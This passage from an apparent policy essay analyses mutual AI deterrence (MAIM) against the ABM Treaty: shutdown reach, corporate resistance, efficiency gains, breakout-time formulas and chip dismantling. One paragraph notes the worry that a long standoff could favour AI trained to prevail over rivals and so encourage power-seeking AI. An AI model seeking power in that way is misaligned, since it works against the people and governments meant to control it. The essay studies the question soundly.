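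A shutdown order would also have to reach the right sites. As Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites able to run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the site that produced it. Sabotaging a training site would come too late once copies of the finished model were elsewhere.

### Would companies agree to stay exposed?

Nixon and Brezhnev could keep most of the ABM Treaty by giving orders to their own armed forces. An American president who promised to keep AI projects vulnerable would depend on private companies. These companies hire guards and install generators and computer security to protect trade secrets and keep their services online for paying customers, and they will keep doing so regardless of deterrence theory. The government would need legal power to stop them.

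Private industry has accepted arms control before. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that let international inspectors into private chemical plants. But that law only required companies to admit inspectors, while a law to preserve mutual vulnerability would forbid them to protect buildings worth billions of dollars against a foreign attack. Companies would probably demand compensation, and their insurers and customers would want to know who would pay if an attack came.

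Chinese companies are less able to defy their government than American ones, so if an American company kept hardening its data centers while it fought the law in court, Chinese officials might suspect Washington of using the case as an excuse. American officials would worry that Beijing could secretly order its companies to harden their data centers.

Companies could also end the vulnerability unintentionally, for commercial reasons. A company that finds a way to train a model with a sixth of the chips will use it, because it saves money. A company that can split a training run between two sites can build wherever power is available. To keep dangerous projects large, governments would have to make their own industries less efficient and then check that the other side had done the same.

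### Deterrence that buys time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that AI deterrence would probably be temporary. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and chips, which don't depend on large clusters in particular places. They argue that MAIM might hold back the most advanced projects for a while, but these improvements would keep accumulating until a developer could pass the old frontier without a big data center.

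The number of sites a rival has to watch could rise quickly as this happens. For example, a country might have five data centers big enough to cross an agreed red line, 30 that are at least a sixth of that size, and 180 that are at least a thirty-sixth. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, all 30 could cross the line after one year and all 180 after two. A rival might be able to threaten five buildings, but threatening 180, most of them running ordinary services, would mean threatening much of the country's economy.

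Deterrence might also affect what kind of AI states build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the worry that a long standoff would favour systems trained to police rivals and prevail over them, which could encourage AI to seek power. They are unsure how much difference this would make, since states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway. But a delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe. They cannot say whether the net effect would be good, but they think deterrence deserves serious consideration if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage appears imminent.

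Barnett and Scher propose ways to make the delay last longer. In their account, a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing, can disrupt it, and has enough time to react. The time available is what they call breakout time, which a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. The condition is

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

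Monitoring would shorten the time to detect a breakout. Countries could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip factories, as the great powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility of banning data centers in bunkers and on submarines, and of tracking every AI chip before any country can hide a large stock.

Efficiency gains make the vulnerability harder to preserve. Suppose a hidden stock of chips would take 36 months to reach a forbidden capability, and a rival needs four months to detect the project and respond. After a year of sixfold progress, the same chips would take six months, which still leaves the rival enough time. After a second year at that rate, they would take one month, and the rival would be too late. To get back to six months, the two sides would have to eliminate five sixths of the chips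 that could be hidden, and do so again the next year.

Dismantling would also help by leaving fewer chips for research. In Tadepalli's model, cutting research compute to a sixth while human labour stayed the same would slow software progress to about 45 percent of its previous pace. Efficiency would then improve a little more than twofold a year instead of sixfold. If AI did the research on the same chips, progress would slow further. An agreement to dismantle could therefore slow the trend that undermines it, but could not stop that trend unless states also restricted research.

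An agreement to destroy chip factories would be far more demanding than a promise not to build bunkers. Most of the world's best AI chips are made in Taiwan, whose government would have to consent to the destruction of its most valuable industry. Barnett and Scher add that if AI could already automate AI research, breakout times might be very short even with few chips, and countries might have to delete their most capable systems. They admit that it would be difficult to prove the systems had been deleted.

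They do not think this result would be good in the long term. They see a high risk of war under a threat of sabotage, and would prefer an international agreement that allowed governments to halt dangerous AI development together. A standoff with close monitoring and fewer data centers would already resemble such an agreement. On this view, the best use of the time MAIM provides is to replace it, which Hendrycks and Khoja also say they want.

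### How support for the ABM Treaty wore away

When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia could still have overwhelmed any defence the United States was likely to build, so the treaty's main purpose was not obsolete. Support for the treaty weakened because Americans began to worry about missiles from other countries. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that countries such as North Korea and Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. The following month North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. In 1999 Congress voted by large majorities to deploy a limited national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

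North Korea and Iran had not signed the treaty, and its limits were never meant for them. An AI agreement would face similar pressure from criminals, terrorists and smaller states. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 have already given data center owners a reason to protect them that has nothing to do with China. A president who wanted to harden American AI projects could cite those strikes, much as President Bush cited terrorists and rogue states in 2001, and China would have to decide whether to believe that the protection was not really aimed at it.

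However, governments would have less time to adapt an agreement on AI. Interceptors improved so slowly that the two governments had decades to argue about the treaty, and its limits still covered the relevant technology when the United States withdrew. With AI, two years of algorithmic progress might let a developer do with 2,800 chips what had taken 100,000. Governments could keep complying with an agreement about large data centers after the projects they feared had moved into small ones.
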